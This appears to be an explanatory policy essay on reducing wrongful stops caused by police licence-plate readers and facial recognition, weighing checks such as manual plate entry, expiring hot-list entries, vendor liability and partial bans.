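Plate readers are easier to improve because most of the missing information already exists. The table pairs four changes with stops they might have prevented.

| Change | Main error it addresses | Stop it might have prevented | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type the plate from the photograph | Misread | Brandon Upchurch in Toledo | Staff time for every alert |
| Show the listed vehicle, its state, and why and when police listed it | Wrong vehicle | The family in Aurora | A change to the vendor's software |
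| Make entries expire | Stale entry | The recovered rental cars in California and South Carolina | Renewing entries for cars still missing |
| Ask the listing agency before a stop | Stale or incomplete entry | Amber Newell in Brookfield | Delay |

Typing the plate works best if the screen hides both the software's transcription and the number on the hot list. The dispatcher types the plate from the photograph, and the software compares that entry with the list. This makes the dispatcher read the plate instead of pressing a "confirm" button without looking. If the photograph is too dark to read, as it was in Denise Green's case, the alert goes no further until an officer reads the actual plate. Typing won't reliably distinguish an O from a zero. At 10 seconds per alert, checking Oakland's nearly 3,000 alerts a day would take more than eight hours of staff time.

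Showing officers the type of vehicle listed in the alert is probably the cheapest change. Aurora police were looking for a motorcycle with Montana plates when they stopped an SUV with Colorado plates, according to the Innocence Project (2026), which filed a court brief on plate readers. The alert in Green's case was for a truck, and the one in Gunnison was for a trailer. An officer who sees "trailer" in large letters has a reason to doubt the alert before drawing a gun. Thieves move plates between vehicles, so a mismatch should lead to another check instead of automatically canceling the alert.

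The Policing Project's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2024) proposes laws requiring officers to confirm the plate number and issuing state by eye before making a stop. Its model law would also require police to update their hot lists daily and whenever a bulletin is issued or canceled.

Daily updates help only if the agency that listed the plate has removed it. Police in Jackson Township, Ohio, detained Michael Smith after an alert linked his plate to a missing juvenile. Cleveland police had already found the juvenile at a hospital but had left the plate on the list, as the Innocence Project recounts from a 2024 court decision. An updated copy of the list would still have included his plate.

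An expiry date removes such entries even if everyone forgets about them. Suppose an owner recovers a stolen car after five days and nobody updates the record. With a 30-day limit, the car can trigger false alerts for another 25 days. A three-day limit prevents those, but police get no alerts for the last two days the car is missing unless someone renews the entry. Los Angeles chose three days for the entries its officers make by hand. The Roseville Police Department allows 30, but only supervisors, detectives and staff at its real-time crime center can add a plate, and internal investigators audit the entries every 60 days. Neither limit applies to records in state or national databases, which produce many of the alerts.

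Police already have a system for calling the agency that listed a record to confirm it. Under the FBI's rules for its national crime database, that agency has 10 minutes to answer an urgent request and an hour to answer a routine one. Officers have to confirm the record before they arrest someone or seize a car, but not before they stop the car. Roseville requires confirmation before the stop.

A car traveling at 40 miles an hour covers nearly seven miles during a 10-minute wait, so some suspects will get away. Officers can often follow the car while they wait. When they can't, the department has to decide whether letting a stolen car go is worse than the risk of stopping a car's rightful owner at gunpoint.

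### What vendors could owe

Customers can't tell from Flock's public accuracy claims how often its alerts are false, and the claims are inconsistent. A Flock representative told the city council in Coralville, Iowa, that its plate recognition was "about 90%", a lower figure than the company usually claims, according to an Innocence Project brief. The brief also cites a local newspaper's report that Flock stopped selling its products to IPVM for testing after IPVM published critical results in 2021.

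A useful report would give the number of alerts sent, how many of them operators rejected, and how many led to stops of the wrong car. The Policing Project reports that Flock and other companies built public dashboards at its urging, so part of the technology for publishing these figures already exists. But the vendor would need customers to record what happened after each alert, which Los Angeles does poorly. Software could require users to enter an outcome before closing an alert, which would take a few seconds each time.

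Washington's law already requires agencies to make face recognition vendors allow independent tests of how accurate their systems are and whether accuracy differs between groups. Independent tests are better than relying on the vendor's own figures, but a laboratory test won't show how often false matches get past human review in a particular police department.

Vendors could also suppress weak matches. A higher threshold would have removed most of the false alerts in the London trials, along with some correct ones. For face searches, vendors could set a minimum score and image quality that detectives can't override. More culprits would then go unidentified, and most of the harm would fall on their victims.

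Sharing liability would give vendors a financial reason to make such improvements. If a vendor pays a share s of the losses from false matches, an improvement that costs C a year and prevents losses of B a year pays for itself when:

**s × B > C**

If better cameras cost $1 million and prevent $3 million in settlements each year, a vendor has a direct reason to install them only when it pays more than a third of the settlements. But if vendors paid settlements in full, police departments would have less reason to check matches.

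Dividing the cost according to what caused the error would avoid some of this problem. The vendor could pay when its software misread a plate and the photograph was unclear, the department when an officer ignored an obvious difference, and the listing agency when it failed to remove an outdated entry. The saved photograph and the characters the dispatcher typed would help settle disputes. Vendors would pass some of the cost back to cities through higher fees, but Flock's agreement with Los Gatos shows that a vendor can accept part of it.

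### When more checks become a better excuse

Adding steps can also lead more people to assume someone else has done the work. At least six people passed along the match identifying Williams, and that didn't protect him. Detroit's new approval form has boxes for DNA, fingerprints, phone records, "witness statements" and "other". A detective could tick one of the last two for evidence that still depends on resemblance, and two commanders could sign without asking what the evidence was.

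A complete form may help the department in court more than it helps the suspect. Police1, a trade publication for police, lists "reduced exposure to lawsuits based on speculation" and a greater ability to defend the program publicly among the practical benefits of safeguards for plate readers. A department can want these benefits for honest reasons, but it would get much the same ones from paperwork that catches no false matches.

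Planted false matches are a good defense against this because they measure how many errors reviewers catch, and a signature can't change that rate. They also create evidence that a plaintiff could use. A department whose reviewers accept half of the planted lookalikes would have difficulty arguing in court that its human check was adequate. That gives departments a reason not to run the tests, so a law or a buyer's contract would probably have to require them.

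Checks can let suspects escape, but this risk is easy to overstate. Roseville's police say they completed every step for a car linked to a felony, then found the suspect outside a business where he had just stolen merchandise. The case shows that officers can check a match carefully and still make an arrest, though it doesn't show how many other suspects they lost.

### Banning some uses

Even a good check depends on people doing it well every time. Banning some uses of the technology avoids that problem and is easier to enforce, because a camera on a pole is easier to see than an officer's inattention. Detroit's settlement relies partly on bans. Police there can't use facial recognition on mobile devices or on live or recorded video, although they can search a still image taken from a recording. The EU allows police to use live facial recognition in public places only in limited circumstances,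 and bans building face databases through untargeted scraping of the internet or surveillance footage.

The case for a ban is strongest where nobody can corroborate a match before it harms someone, which is often true in shops. Having two reviewers compare the same pictures may not help much in those cases.

Some opponents would object even if the systems never made mistakes. The Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026) argues that Norfolk's network of plate readers is a search under the Fourth Amendment because it records so much of people's movements. A lower court had ruled for the city, finding that the cameras don't capture the whole of anyone's movements. Better verification would not answer the brief's argument, because it concerns every driver the cameras record, including those whose plates they read correctly.

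The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Westchester Drivers Challenge County Police Department's Warrantless Mass Vehicle Surveillance System* describes a similar suit in New York, where drivers want a court to shut down a county network of at least 575 cameras.

A complete ban would also remove the benefits, including the arrests London police make with live facial recognition and the stolen cars Los Angeles police recover after plate alerts. Police would then rely more on witnesses and patrol officers, who also misidentify people.

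Narrower bans can target the uses that fail most often. Detroit's rules on face recognition don't cover vehicles. According to the Innocence Project, after witnesses to a shooting there reported a Dodge Charger, police searched for Chargers that cameras had recorded in the area and found Isoke Robinson's two miles from the scene. They handcuffed her and impounded the car for three weeks. Her car had intact fog lights, but the car in the shooting had none. The city could keep its plate readers and still require independent evidence before officers detain someone over a car's appearance, as it now does before they arrest someone over a face match.
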